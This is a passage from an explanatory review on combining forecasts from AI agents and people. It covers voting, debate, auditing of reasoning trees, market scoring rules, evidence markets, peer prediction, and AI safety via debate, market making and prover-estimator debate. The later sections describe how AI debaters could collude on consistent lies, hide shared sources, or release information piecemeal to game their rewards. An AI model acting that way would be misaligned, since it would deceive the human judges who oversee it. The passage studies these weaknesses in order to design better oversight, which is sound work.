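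The evidence for dividing the documents is weaker. When Li and colleagues ran the full method three times, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The version that gave everyone all the documents scored 0.193, so its apparent disadvantage of 0.015 may be mostly luck. The repeated runs gave stronger support for exchanging forecasts and rationales, which improved the score from 0.208 to 0.189 for GPT-5.4-mini, from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 0.209 to 0.204 for Llama-4-Scout.

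Li and colleagues also suggest that private documents protect agents from herding. The exchange reduced the variance among agents' forecasts by 73% under the full method and by 90% to 92% when everyone had all the documents. But the reduction was as large with randomly assigned private documents as with shared ones, so having different evidence did not in itself limit the convergence.

### Examining the point of disagreement

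Another approach changes how the system chooses among the agents' answers, without changing their evidence. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, which divides each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a tree. Agents that reason alike share a branch, and the tree forks where their reasoning diverges. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the branch whose reasoning it judges better.

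In one case, several agents agreed on how to work out a pizza order, but one branch confused quantities for different pizza sizes and another added a guest whom the problem never mentioned. The auditor rejected both and followed the minority. Three agents that make the same mistake form one branch, so their reasoning gets no extra weight at the fork, although the system can still fall back on the majority if its final candidates disagree. The program merges branches by comparing embeddings, which in Bara's experiment grouped reports by wording rather than by source. That weakness matters less here, because an unmerged paraphrase creates an unnecessary comparison instead of an extra vote.

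Yang and colleagues applied AgentAuditor to the output of four systems of cooperating agents. Compared with majority voting, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on mathematics and general knowledge. With agents that debated, for example, accuracy on the school mathematics set GSM8K rose from 83.5% to 87.4%. A language model that read all the reasoning and picked an answer did about as well as the vote. But the auditor had extra training on disagreements with known answers, so the tree may not account for the whole gain. When the agents ran on the stronger Qwen-7B, the gain on GSM8K was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

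AgentAuditor helps most when the majority is wrong and a minority is right. It chose the right answer in 65% of such cases on GSM8K and overturned about 3% of correct majorities. At those rates, it improves accuracy as long as there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. On a set of competition problems, it chose the right answer in 82% of the cases where only a minority had it, but 9 out of 11 is also 82%, so the sample may have been tiny. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when all the agents follow the same wrong reasoning.

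*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the minority in a debate is right. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic debated 1,754 questions for two rounds, and 686 debates ended in a two-to-one split. The minority was right in 25.5% of these. Always choosing correctly between the two sides would have raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

He and colleagues recovered a small part of that. They trained a conventional classifier on features of the debates, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and who changed position. It overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. GPT-4o read the same debates and overturned 164 majorities, but only 70 of them correctly, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The classifier's gain may be overstated, because they chose a separate threshold for each set of questions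 after seeing which worked best. A single threshold, also chosen afterwards, gave a gain of 1.1 points.

### How much does different evidence explain?

These results look less contradictory when sorted by what the members knew before they talked.

| Group | Evidence before talking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stasser and Titus's students | Divided among members | Much worse than groups with all the evidence |
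| Navajas and colleagues' audience | Each person's own knowledge | Four discussions beat thousands of separate guesses |
| Choi and colleagues' agents | Same question, same model | Debate 2.5 to 3.1 points behind voting |
| Batra and colleagues' agents | Same question, same model | Debate 0.5 to 1.2 points ahead of voting |
| Yang and colleagues' agents | Same question | Auditing 3.2 points ahead of voting |
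| Li and colleagues' agents | Partly different documents | Exchange improved the Brier score by 0.005 to 0.021 |

A lack of different evidence explains the weak results for copies of one model quite well. The copies can report only their own readings of the question, and a vote already uses much of the variety in those readings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the students with a hidden profile had the most to tell each other and still mostly chose the wrong candidate. AgentAuditor gained several points even though no agent had private evidence, because some agents had reasoned correctly and the auditor could find out which. Choi and colleagues also found one case where debate beat voting without different evidence. When they gave copies of Qwen roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate reached 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote.

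The members' knowledge limits how much a discussion could add, but the gain also depends on whether they share what they know and whether the better reasons persuade the group. Li and colleagues' agents benefited from exchanging rationales but not from exchanging numbers, although the documents were divided among them in the same way both times.

A proper test would compare agents with the same documents and agents with different documents, each with and without an exchange of reasons. Li and colleagues' main results cover three of these four conditions. The fourth is agents that all have every document and don't talk, and the closest result comes from running one model several times on all the documents and combining its answers, which scored 0.221. Exchanging rationales improved the score by 0.028 both when every agent had all the documents (from 0.221 to 0.193) and when the documents were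 divided among them (from 0.206 to 0.178). This comparison is rough because the instructions and the averaging rule also differed. Thirty documents can be interpreted in many more ways than a short exam question, which may be why talking helped even when every agent had the same documents.

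## How could a market pay for arguments that add something new?

The agents in these experiments exchanged rationales because their instructions required it. People often have less incentive to share theirs, because writing out an argument takes time, and an analyst with good grounds to expect a default may earn more by trading on them than by explaining them. Several researchers have therefore designed markets and payment rules that reward people for their reasons, ideally only for what each reason adds to those already on record.

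### What a prediction market pays for

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If shares that pay out when a firm defaults cost 50 cents, an analyst who has read the firm's accounts and puts the chance of default at 70% can expect a profit on every share she buys for less than 70 cents. Her purchases push the price toward her estimate but don't reveal her reasons. Her profit depends on the price she pays and whether the firm defaults, so explaining her reasons would not increase it, and explaining them too early would let others buy the cheap shares first.

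The economist Robin Hanson proposed a payment rule in 2003 that makes this explicit. Under his market scoring rule, forecasters take turns replacing the current forecast. Once everyone knows the outcome, each forecaster receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. With log scores, where p is the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened, the rule is

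payment = ln(new p) − ln(previous p)

Suppose a first argument moves the forecast of default from 50% to 70%. Its author receives ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.336, if the firm defaults, and pays 0.511 if it doesn't. If 70% is the right figure, she gains 0.082 on average. If someone then restates her argument and the reader recognizes it, the forecast stays at 70% and the person who restated it earns nothing.

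A reader who mistakes the restatement for separate evidence will move to 84.5% instead. If the scheme pays contributors for moving the reader, the restater receives 0.188 if the firm defaults and pays 0.659 if it doesn't. The right probability of default is still 70%, so he loses 0.066 on average (0.7 × 0.188 − 0.3 × 0.659).

| Contribution | Forecast moves | If the firm defaults | If it doesn't | Average |
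|---|---|---|---|---|
| First argument | 50% to 70% | +0.336 | −0.511 | +0.082 |
| Restatement, recognized | Stays at 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restatement, counted twice | 70% to 84.5% | +0.188 | −0.659 | −0.066 |
| Separate argument that agrees | 70% to 84.5% | +0.188 | −0.659 | +0.057 |

The last two rows differ only in how often the firm defaults, 70% of the time in one and 84.5% in the other. A restater who wrongly believes his evidence is separate will therefore expect a profit, so the loss deters only people who know they are repeating something. A mistaken restater will also profit 70% of the time, so he may need many questions to discover his mistake.

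Moving the forecast from 50% to 60% and then to 70% earns the same total as moving it straight to 70%, so nobody can earn more by splitting an argument among several accounts. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the sponsor pays at most ln 2, or about 0.693, in total.

A program can turn the same rule into a share market by raising the price as people buy. At a scale of $100 per unit of log score, a buyer who moves the price from 50 to 70 cents buys about 85 shares for a total of $51. The buyer makes $34 if the firm defaults and loses $51 if it doesn't, which is 100 times the payments in the first row. Both versions pay people for moving a forecast, whether or not they give a reason.

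### Paying experts to explain themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a "deliberation mechanism" to buy the reasons too. Experts report one at a time to a supervisor who has no evidence of their own. Each expert sees the earlier reports, announces a probability and decides whether to spend effort on a rationale. After each report, the supervisor updates the forecast and passes it to the principal, the client who wants the answer. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays the supervisor for the accuracy of every forecast. Each expert's payment follows the market scoring rule and depends on how much the supervisor's forecast improved after that expert's report.

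This alone would not lead experts to write rationales. An expert who has taken all the earlier reports into account has the best available probability, so a supervisor who believes her will adopt it. Writing a rationale would take her time without changing the supervisor's forecast or her payment.

The experts who come after her need her rationale because it lets them subtract the evidence they share with her. When the experts' evidence partly overlaps, this makes the supervisor's later forecasts more accurate on average. The supervisor therefore gains from rationales, although each expert would rather not write one.

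Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having the supervisor commit in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale. A bare number then leaves the forecast unchanged and earns nothing. The principal also has to scale up the payments enough to cover the cost of writing. For example, if a rationale takes $20 of an expert's time and improves the log score by 0.082 on average, the scale has to be above $243 per unit. A second analyst with separate evidence of the same strength would improve the score by 0.069 on average, including cases where the two disagree, so the scale would have to be above $288. No scale would make it worthwhile to write up a pure copy, because it wouldn't improve the score.

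At a scale of $243, an expert who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains $82 or loses $124, for an average gain of $20. Many people would refuse that bet even if it paid slightly more. The calculation also averages over everything the expert might have found. If she already knows that her evidence supports only 55%, she can expect about $1 and does better to stay silent. The scheme is therefore likely to miss small pieces of evidence, even when many of them would add up to a large one.

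The commitment is also hard to keep. A supervisor who receives an honest but unexplained forecast of 70% would improve the score by adopting it, and the principal pays for accuracy. The supervisor must therefore be unable to adopt such forecasts, perhaps because a program enforces the rule. Such a program would also exclude people like the chicken-sexers, who know something but can't explain it.

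### Why the rationale need not be true

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that an expert who expects everyone else to be honest can't gain by lying. An expert who misreports her probability loses money on average, so the result is strict for probabilities. It is only weak for rationales, because she receives the same payment for any rationale that supports her true probability.

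Suppose an analyst bases her 70% forecast on the rating report but writes that a supplier told her about the firm's troubles. The supervisor moves to 70% whether or not she lies, so her payment is the same. The next analyst has read the same rating report. Because of her lie, he thinks the report is new evidence, raises the forecast to 84.5%, and loses 0.066 on average.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each expert a share of the supervisor's later score. The first analyst would then lose money if her false rationale misled her successors, so she would have a reason to name the real source. This remedy may matter more than the word "weakly" implies, because their proof assumes that a true rationale and a false one take the same effort. Inventing a supplier can be much easier than explaining a balance sheet, and when lying is easier, an expert without a stake in the later forecasts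 would strictly prefer to lie.

### Markets, trees and questions without an answer

The mechanism can also run as a market. The supervisor reads each expert's rationale and trades on the expert's behalf against a program operated by the principal. If an expert gives no rationale, the supervisor makes no trade for them. Experts could also send money with their reports to set the size of the position the supervisor takes for them.

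For large groups, Srinivasan and colleagues propose a tree of supervisors. Each supervisor hears from a small group and sends a combined forecast and rationale to the next level. The combined rationales would have to keep track of their sources, because two branches might rely on the same rating report without either supervisor knowing.

Another version doesn't require a known outcome, so it could handle questions such as whether a policy worked. After each report, the process has a small fixed probability of ending, and the principal's final forecast is used in place of the outcome. Experts earn money by moving the forecast toward its final value. If the chance of ending is small enough, many people will usually report after any given expert, so nobody can count on a misleading argument still affecting the final forecast.

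Double counting is a greater danger when payments depend on the final forecast, because that forecast may include the double counting. When payments depended on what happened to the firm, the expert who restated an earlier argument and moved the forecast from 70% to 84.5% lost 0.066 on average. If payments depend on the final forecast and it stays at 84.5%, he gains 0.057. He loses money only if a later expert notices the repetition and corrects it, so he would profit if later readers made the same mistake.

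Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future work. They suggest using a language model as the supervisor, since it could read many rationales and would need no payment. The closest evidence is from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which compared ways of combining ten forecasts by language-model agents. A supervising model that looked for disagreements among the forecasts and searched the news to resolve them scored 0.1125, where lower is better. A model that combined the forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, and a model that had to pick a single forecast from the ten scored 0.1191. Some of the supervisor's advantage may have come from the extra searches. The comparison also involved no payments, so it doesn't show whether payments would produce better reasons.

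A supervisor model that reads the rationales and forms its own view might also double count evidence, as GPT-5.5 did with papers from one medical trial. With such a supervisor, an expert would have a financial reason to write "this repeats the first report", because he would lose money on average if the forecast moved too far.

### When to reveal an argument

An expert who can choose when to speak may do better by waiting. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, show that this depends on whether pieces of information lose or gain value when others are already known. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, clouds and a falling barometer are substitutes, because each is less useful once the other is known. Temperature and dew point are complements, because each alone is little help in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

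The table gives the average payment for revealing each of two pieces of evidence, calculated before anyone knows which way the evidence points. The third row uses a question from *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), in which language models traded in a market with a log scoring rule. In that question, a company's profits pass a target if at least two of three conditions hold. The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent and that each has a 50% chance of holding.

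| Evidence | First to be revealed | Second to be revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sources, each right 70% of the time | 0.082 | 0.069 |
| Two copies of one such source | 0.082 | 0 |
| Two of the three conditions | 0.131 | 0.216 |
| The votes of the two houses of parliament | 0 | 0.693 |

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of the two pieces. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob will report honestly because he has only one turn. Alice will know both pieces by her last turn, so the two of them will share a fixed total. If she reveals her evidence on her first turn, she gets the first payment and Bob gets the second. If she waits, the payments are reversed. She should reveal her evidence at once with separate sources, and wait with two of the three conditions.

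Chen and Waggoner prove a general version of this for any number of traders. If the pieces of evidence are substitutes in a strong sense that also covers revealing only part of what one knows, traders rush to reveal them in every equilibrium. If the pieces are strong complements, traders delay as long as possible. Chen and Waggoner also asked whether a market designer could always choose a scoring rule that turns the available evidence into substitutes, and their answer is largely negative.

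Copies are substitutes under any scoring rule, and the first person to reveal the source receives the whole payment. If three analysts have read the rating report, the first to mention it earns 0.082 and the others earn nothing. This rewards analysts for reporting obvious evidence quickly, but it also gives the slower ones a reason to look for different evidence.

The two houses of parliament are a harder case. Chen and Waggoner's theorems exclude it, because a forecast of 50% doesn't reveal which way a house voted. A written reason would reveal the vote, but the analyst who published the first vote would earn nothing and the one who then published the second would earn the full 0.693, so both would still want to go last.

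The deliberation mechanism avoids this by giving each expert a single turn in a fixed order. If experts could choose when to arrive, those with complementary evidence would again have a reason to wait.

### Paying for evidence separately

A market can also pay for evidence that leaves the forecast unchanged. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, let traders submit a forecast, evidence or both. Their payment rule is

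payment = β(new) × ln(new p) − β(old) × ln(previous p)

where β is the scale of the payments and falls as good evidence accumulates. Since the logarithm of a probability is negative, a trader who lowers β by submitting evidence gains money even without changing the forecast. If the forecast is 70% and her evidence reduces β from $100 to $90, she earns $3.57 if the firm defaults and $12.04 if it doesn't, an average of $6.11. The same evidence would earn $6.93 at a forecast of 50% but only $1.99 on average at 95%, so the market pays most for evidence when it is most uncertain.

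This has two advantages over the deliberation mechanism. Someone who dislikes risk can contribute evidence without betting on the outcome, and someone who can't explain a hunch can still trade on it. The market could also pay an analyst who found two facts that cancel out, even though a rule that paid only for moving the forecast would pay them nothing.

But the payment now depends on a measure of evidence quality, and Hossain and colleagues largely assume that this measure works. The measure should give no credit to irrelevant, false or duplicate evidence. They propose that a language model decide which submissions to accept. Traders who disagree can bid for the right to challenge the decision, and the winning bidder puts down a deposit and writes a counter-argument. If the model reverses its decision, the challenger gets the deposit back with a small reward. Otherwise the market keeps the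 deposit.

A challenge can correct a mistake that a trader notices, but the first decision still depends on a model recognizing duplicates, which Hossain and colleagues define by meaning rather than source. The market also can't give partial credit, because it either accepts or rejects each submission. In their main example, traders submit test questions to determine which language model is best at a task, and the market adds each accepted question's quality score to the total. If traders submitted ten slight variations of one question, the market would count all ten unless the judge rejected nine of them.

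Duplicates are a bigger problem when the evidence also determines the answer, as it does in that example. The market closes after a set number of submissions and then picks the winner at random, with better chances for a model that answered more of the questions correctly. To stop traders from influencing the result by withholding evidence, the designers have to make the draw less sensitive to the scores. Suppose one trader holds 10 of the 100 questions, and the designers want withholding them to change each of the two models' chances by at most 2.5 percentage points. Their formula then gives a model with 60% correct answers only a 52.5% chance of beating one with 40%. Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the draw and read the scores directly. But if the questions repeat one another, the scores count the same evidence more than once, as a count of votes can.

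### Scoring text by predicting other texts

Some contributions, such as reviews of scientific papers, are opinions that are never checked against an outcome. Peer prediction pays people for such opinions according to how well each person's report predicts someone else's. Earlier versions worked mainly for ratings and multiple-choice answers, because calculating the payment requires the probability of one report given another.

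*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate these probabilities for written reviews. The basic method rewards a review for helping the model predict another reviewer's text. A second method rewards only the help a review adds beyond a synopsis, such as the abstract of the paper under review. Otherwise, a reviewer could earn money by paraphrasing the abstract, which the other reviewer will probably also mention. Before scoring, a language model also summarizes the reviews in a standard style, so that similar wording earns less.

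They tested both methods on reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and using the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered it further. The method that subtracted the synopsis penalized both models' reviews more than the other method did. These results compare averages across groups of reviews, so they don't show that the score is reliable for a single review.

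Neither method can detect when one reviewer copies another, though the synopsis method can detect copying from the abstract. Suppose reviewers of a paper mention a missing control group 20% of the time, and one review that mentions it raises the model's prediction for the next to 50%. If the reward is the increase in log probability, the first reviewer gets 0.92 when the second also mentions the flaw and loses 0.47 when he doesn't, which averages 0.22 if they work separately. If the second copies the first, the reward is 0.92 every time. Bara makes the same point about peer prediction in general, that a payment for agreement can reward copying because agreement doesn't show whether people reached it independently.

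Peer prediction also pays little for a reason that only one person has found. If a reviewer spots a fatal error in a proof, and hardly anyone else would notice it, pointing it out barely changes the prediction of what others will write, so she earns almost nothing for it. A forecasting market could reduce the first problem by using the record of earlier arguments as the synopsis, so that repeating them would earn nothing. But it would still favour new reasons that later contributors also happen to mention.

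When a correct text is available, a program can score contributions against it, as Wu and Hartline do in *ElicitationGPT* (2024). *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) likewise uses language models to convert text into numbers that can be scored, then searches for the most suitable rule among those that reward honest reports. Such a score depends only on the submitted text and the correct one, so identical submissions get the same score. To pay for new reasons, the program would have to score the whole record before and after each addition, as a market scoring rule does for forecasts.

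### The reward for hiding a source

When separate evidence gets more influence than repeated evidence, contributors can gain by hiding that their evidence comes from a common source. Bara notes that a group can even invent sources that appear unrelated.

Whether disguising a copy is profitable depends on what the market pays for. Under a rule that pays only for improving the forecast of a known outcome, the analyst who disguised a copy and moved the forecast from 70% to 84.5% lost 0.066 on average, or $16 at a scale of $243. If a sponsor also paid a bonus for each source that appeared independent, the disguise would become profitable once the bonus exceeded $16. In an evidence market, a disguised copy that got past the judge could earn the average of $6.11 without betting on the outcome.

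Some contributors care more about the forecast than about the payment. The firm's competitor might spend $16 to make default look more likely, especially if customers read the forecast. Larger payments would make this more expensive but would also increase the risk for honest experts.

A market scoring rule pays people to uncover such tricks. Someone who shows that both arguments came from the same rating report can bring the forecast back from 84.5% to 70% and earn 0.066 on average, the same amount the restater lost. But the investigator has to find the common source first, and the restater has an incentive to remove the clues. Requiring contributors to list their sources would not remove that incentive, because under any scheme that paid for apparent independence, an analyst who admitted using the rating report would earn less than one who successfully hid it.

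Bara concludes that a complete scheme would have to jointly address the reports, the declared sources and the rule for combining them, so that nobody could gain by misreporting a source. He leaves the design of such a scheme as an open problem.

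## Can a debate expose redundant reasons?

A market pays anyone who exposes a disguised copy, but nobody in it is assigned to look for one. In an adversarial debate, an opponent has that job. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such debates as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent who said "the most useful true thing", and one agent can win only if the other loses. Copies of a model that exchange answers before a vote have no such reason to find fault with one another.

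In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each reply addresses the most important point instead of listing every advantage of both places, so the judge has to check only the last reply. The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

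### Three reasons from two sources

Suppose Alice and Bob debate how likely a firm is to default, starting from even odds. Alice says 92.7% and gives three reasons: a newspaper reports that the firm can barely pay its lenders, a bank's analyst writes that the firm's interest cover is too low, and a supplier says that the firm pays late. She claims that each reason multiplies the odds by 7/3.

Bob says 84.5%. He argues that the journalist and the analyst both relied on the same credit-rating report, and he shows the judge a footnote in the analyst's note and a sentence in the article that credits the rating agency. Counting the report only once leaves two factors of 7/3, which give 84.5%.

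Alice can reply that the journalist also interviewed the firm's finance director. If the interview produced new information, the article should get a factor above 1. The dispute is now about one paragraph, which the judge can read.

Bob can win only if he knows or can find out where both reasons came from, and the judge can check what he says. Irving and colleagues let debaters show the judge short extracts from long documents, but only if the extracts can't be faked. They point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. If the journalist had relied on an unnamed informant at the rating agency, Bob could lose even if he was right about the overlap.

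The judge also has to draw the right conclusion. GPT-5.5 could identify two medical papers as coming from one trial and still counted both, so Bob may have to explain the arithmetic as well as the common source. The judge also has to be able to reject a false accusation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that language models sometimes invent problems when they criticize other models' work. If Alice's three reasons were separate and Bob invented a common source, a judge who believed him would lower a correct forecast of 92.7% to 84.5%.

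### One flaw or the whole case?

Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, a debater wins by showing one flaw in the opponent's case. In ordinary competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. The one-flaw rule lets a short debate settle a long argument, but it suits proofs better than forecasts. Bob has removed one of Alice's three reasons, but default is still very likely. A judge who rejected her whole case because of that flaw would make a worse forecast than one who never noticed the overlap.

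Irving and colleagues recognize this difficulty with arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. With redundant reasons, Alice would have to state how much each reason adds to the ones before it. Bob can't attack her true statement that the firm's interest cover is low, but he can attack her claim that it multiplies the odds by a further 7/3.

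They also suggest that one debater summarize all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly, they write, when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general. Log odds can be added if each reason's weight already accounts for the others. In a summary of this kind, failing to account for an overlap would make at least one weight wrong, and the opponent could challenge that weight.

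### Overlaps that nobody mentions

A debate can't expose an overlap that neither debater knows about, such as two polls that miss the same voters. Irving and colleagues want debaters of equal strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Two copies of one model are equally strong, but they also have the same gaps in their knowledge. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover but wouldn't reveal an overlap that both had missed.

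Debaters can also keep quiet about an overlap they both know about. The rules allow them to give the same answer, so suppose Alice and Bob have both announced 92.7% for the same three reasons. If Alice then shows that two of the reasons share a source, she refutes her own answer as well as Bob's and gains no advantage. She would have done better to announce 84.5% at the start and expose the overlap then. She has an incentive to do this only because one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues warn that if both agents were rewarded for seeming honest, they could collude on consistent lies.

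Debaters can also have reason to stay silent when each has counted a source twice. Suppose Alice has counted a damaging report twice, with a factor of 7/3 each time, and Bob has counted a reassuring one twice, with a factor of 3/7 each time. If one exposed the other's double counting, the other would retaliate, and the forecast would end at 50%, where it began. Their silence doesn't change the forecast, but the judge will think it rests on four sources when it rests on two.

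### Rewarding arguments that change the judge's mind

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) replaces the two opponents with a predictor and an arguer. The predictor forecasts the judge's final opinion, and the arguer looks for an argument that will move the judge as far as possible from that forecast. The predictor then takes the argument into account and forecasts again, and the two continue until the forecasts stop changing. The predictor's reward depends on how well it forecasts the judge's final opinion, and the arguer's depends on how far it moves the forecast. After training, the developer keeps only the predictor.

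Suppose the forecast of default starts at 50%. The arguer presents the credit-rating report, which moves the forecast to 70% and earns the arguer 20 points. The arguer then presents the newspaper article that repeats the report. An ideal judge would stay at 70%, so the arguer would earn nothing. A judge who mistook the article for separate evidence would move to 84.5%, and the arguer would earn another 14.5 points. Five versions of the same report would move this judge to 98.6%.

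Under a market scoring rule, someone who knowingly restated the report would lose money on average. Hubinger's arguer faces no such loss, because its reward depends only on opinions, not on whether the firm defaults.

The arguer can earn another 14.5 points by showing that the article is a copy, which returns the judge from 84.5% to 70%. A predictor that has learned to expect this correction will stay at 70% when it sees the copy, so presenting the copy earns nothing. The process therefore reaches the right forecast if the arguer can find the common source and the judge accepts the correction. To help with the search, Hubinger would let the arguer question the earlier versions of itself that produced each argument and inspect their internal workings.

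The arguer must also care only about its next reward. Hubinger warns that an arguer that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. Paul Christiano had found the same weakness in an earlier proposal by Katja Grace for buying the truth from a liar. Such an arguer could also present a copy of earlier evidence as new, then reveal one step later that it was a copy. It would collect a reward both times if the predictor didn't anticipate this.

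*From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which develops market making for groups of language models, describes it as turning the search for truth into "an equilibrium of incentives". An equilibrium here means only that no further argument would change the judge's mind, so 98.6% is also an equilibrium if nobody can show the judge that the five versions came from one report.

A comment on Hubinger's post adds that market making demands more of the judge than debate does. A debate judge only has to recognize the better of two arguments, but a market-making judge has to reach the right answer from the arguments presented. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time. Debaters who disagree about the total can narrow the dispute to one half of the list, then a quarter, and reach a single number in ten steps. With market making, the judge would need about a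 thousand arguments. A forecast that cites hundreds of articles would pose a similar problem.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

Debaters can narrow a dispute only if the challenger knows which claim to challenge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes named in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments. For example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the claim is false, but neither can find the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he can only guess which one to challenge.

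Redundant reasons can pose the same problem. If thirty reports agree much more closely than independent reports would, Bob can infer that some are copies, but not which ones.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. He doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges whether Bob's probability was right.

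The earlier rounds test whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the one he gave for the claim above them. Alice gains if they don't fit and she predicted the direction of the error. The rewards grow each round, so Bob eventually loses more from any lie than he gained from it.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be only 10 points off. After another round of the same kind, it will be at most about 1 point off. Alice gains only from errors she can find, so she earns very little.

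### How the estimator handles dependence

If ten subclaims were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true 35% of the time. Bob knows that one is false, so the real chance that all ten are true is zero. He therefore reports a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarizes the method as Bob estimating the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, which can convey the same information.

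A joint distribution can also represent a shared source. Suppose Alice's claim is true if at least two of three subclaims are true, and Bob gives each a 70% chance. If the subclaims are independent, her claim has a 78.4% chance of being true. If two of them come from one report and are always true or false together, the chance is 70%, because her claim is then true exactly when those two are.

But Bob has to know about the shared report to choose the right figure, and the protocol has no step for the judge to check his view of it. Alice can challenge only the probability of a single subclaim. The number of combinations also doubles with each added subclaim, from 8 for three subclaims to more than a million for twenty, so Alice has to keep her lists short.

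The protocol also assumes that Bob has the same abilities and knowledge as Alice. In a discussion below the summary, Irving says that the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model. He thinks that a similar Bob who could see Alice's thoughts or context would be hard to deceive. Without that access, Bob would be at a disadvantage, because someone who has deliberately disguised a copy knows where the overlap is.

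### What stability requires

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument has a stability factor of s if the conclusion then has a probability of at most s × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related.

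Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug show it works. If eight of twelve studies support the drug and two of those eight turn out to be flawed, the studies split six to six and the majority disappears. If the two flawed studies are picked at random, each of the eight has only a 25% risk of being flawed, but the majority always disappears. This is the worst case, so the stability factor is 4.

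If each of the eight has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority disappears 0.3% of the time when the errors are independent and 1% of the time when all eight used the same flawed data. The stability factor guarantees that the figure never exceeds 4%. A judge can therefore limit the damage from shared grounds in an argument of this kind without measuring how much the grounds overlap.

A proof with 100 essential steps has a factor of 100. Even if each step had only a 1% chance of error, the proof would be certain to fail if exactly one step were wrong every time. Alice may lose with such an argument even if it is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because an honest Bob can still beat false arguments on average, whether or not they are stable. Their first definition of stability used conditional probabilities,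 which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever the claims judged by the human have enough independent evidence. They ask whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent, but leave the question open. If the judge could not, the debaters would need to identify redundant evidence before they could rely on the protocol.

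Barnes praised the technical work in a comment but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. She thought the debaters in her own experiments might have avoided some of the trouble by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

### What experiments have measured

The first debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs that could see the whole image argued about which digit it showed, and a judging program saw only the six pixels they revealed. From six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. After a debate in which the dishonest side had to name its false digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. When the dishonest side could change its answer, the judge was right 74.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues conclude that committing to a claim makes lying harder. This also supports making Alice state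 the weight of each reason before Bob replies.

Later researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes this work, including a finding that stronger language models made worse consultants because judges agreed with them more often.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' accuracy before and after debates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect.

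| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, related subtopics | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

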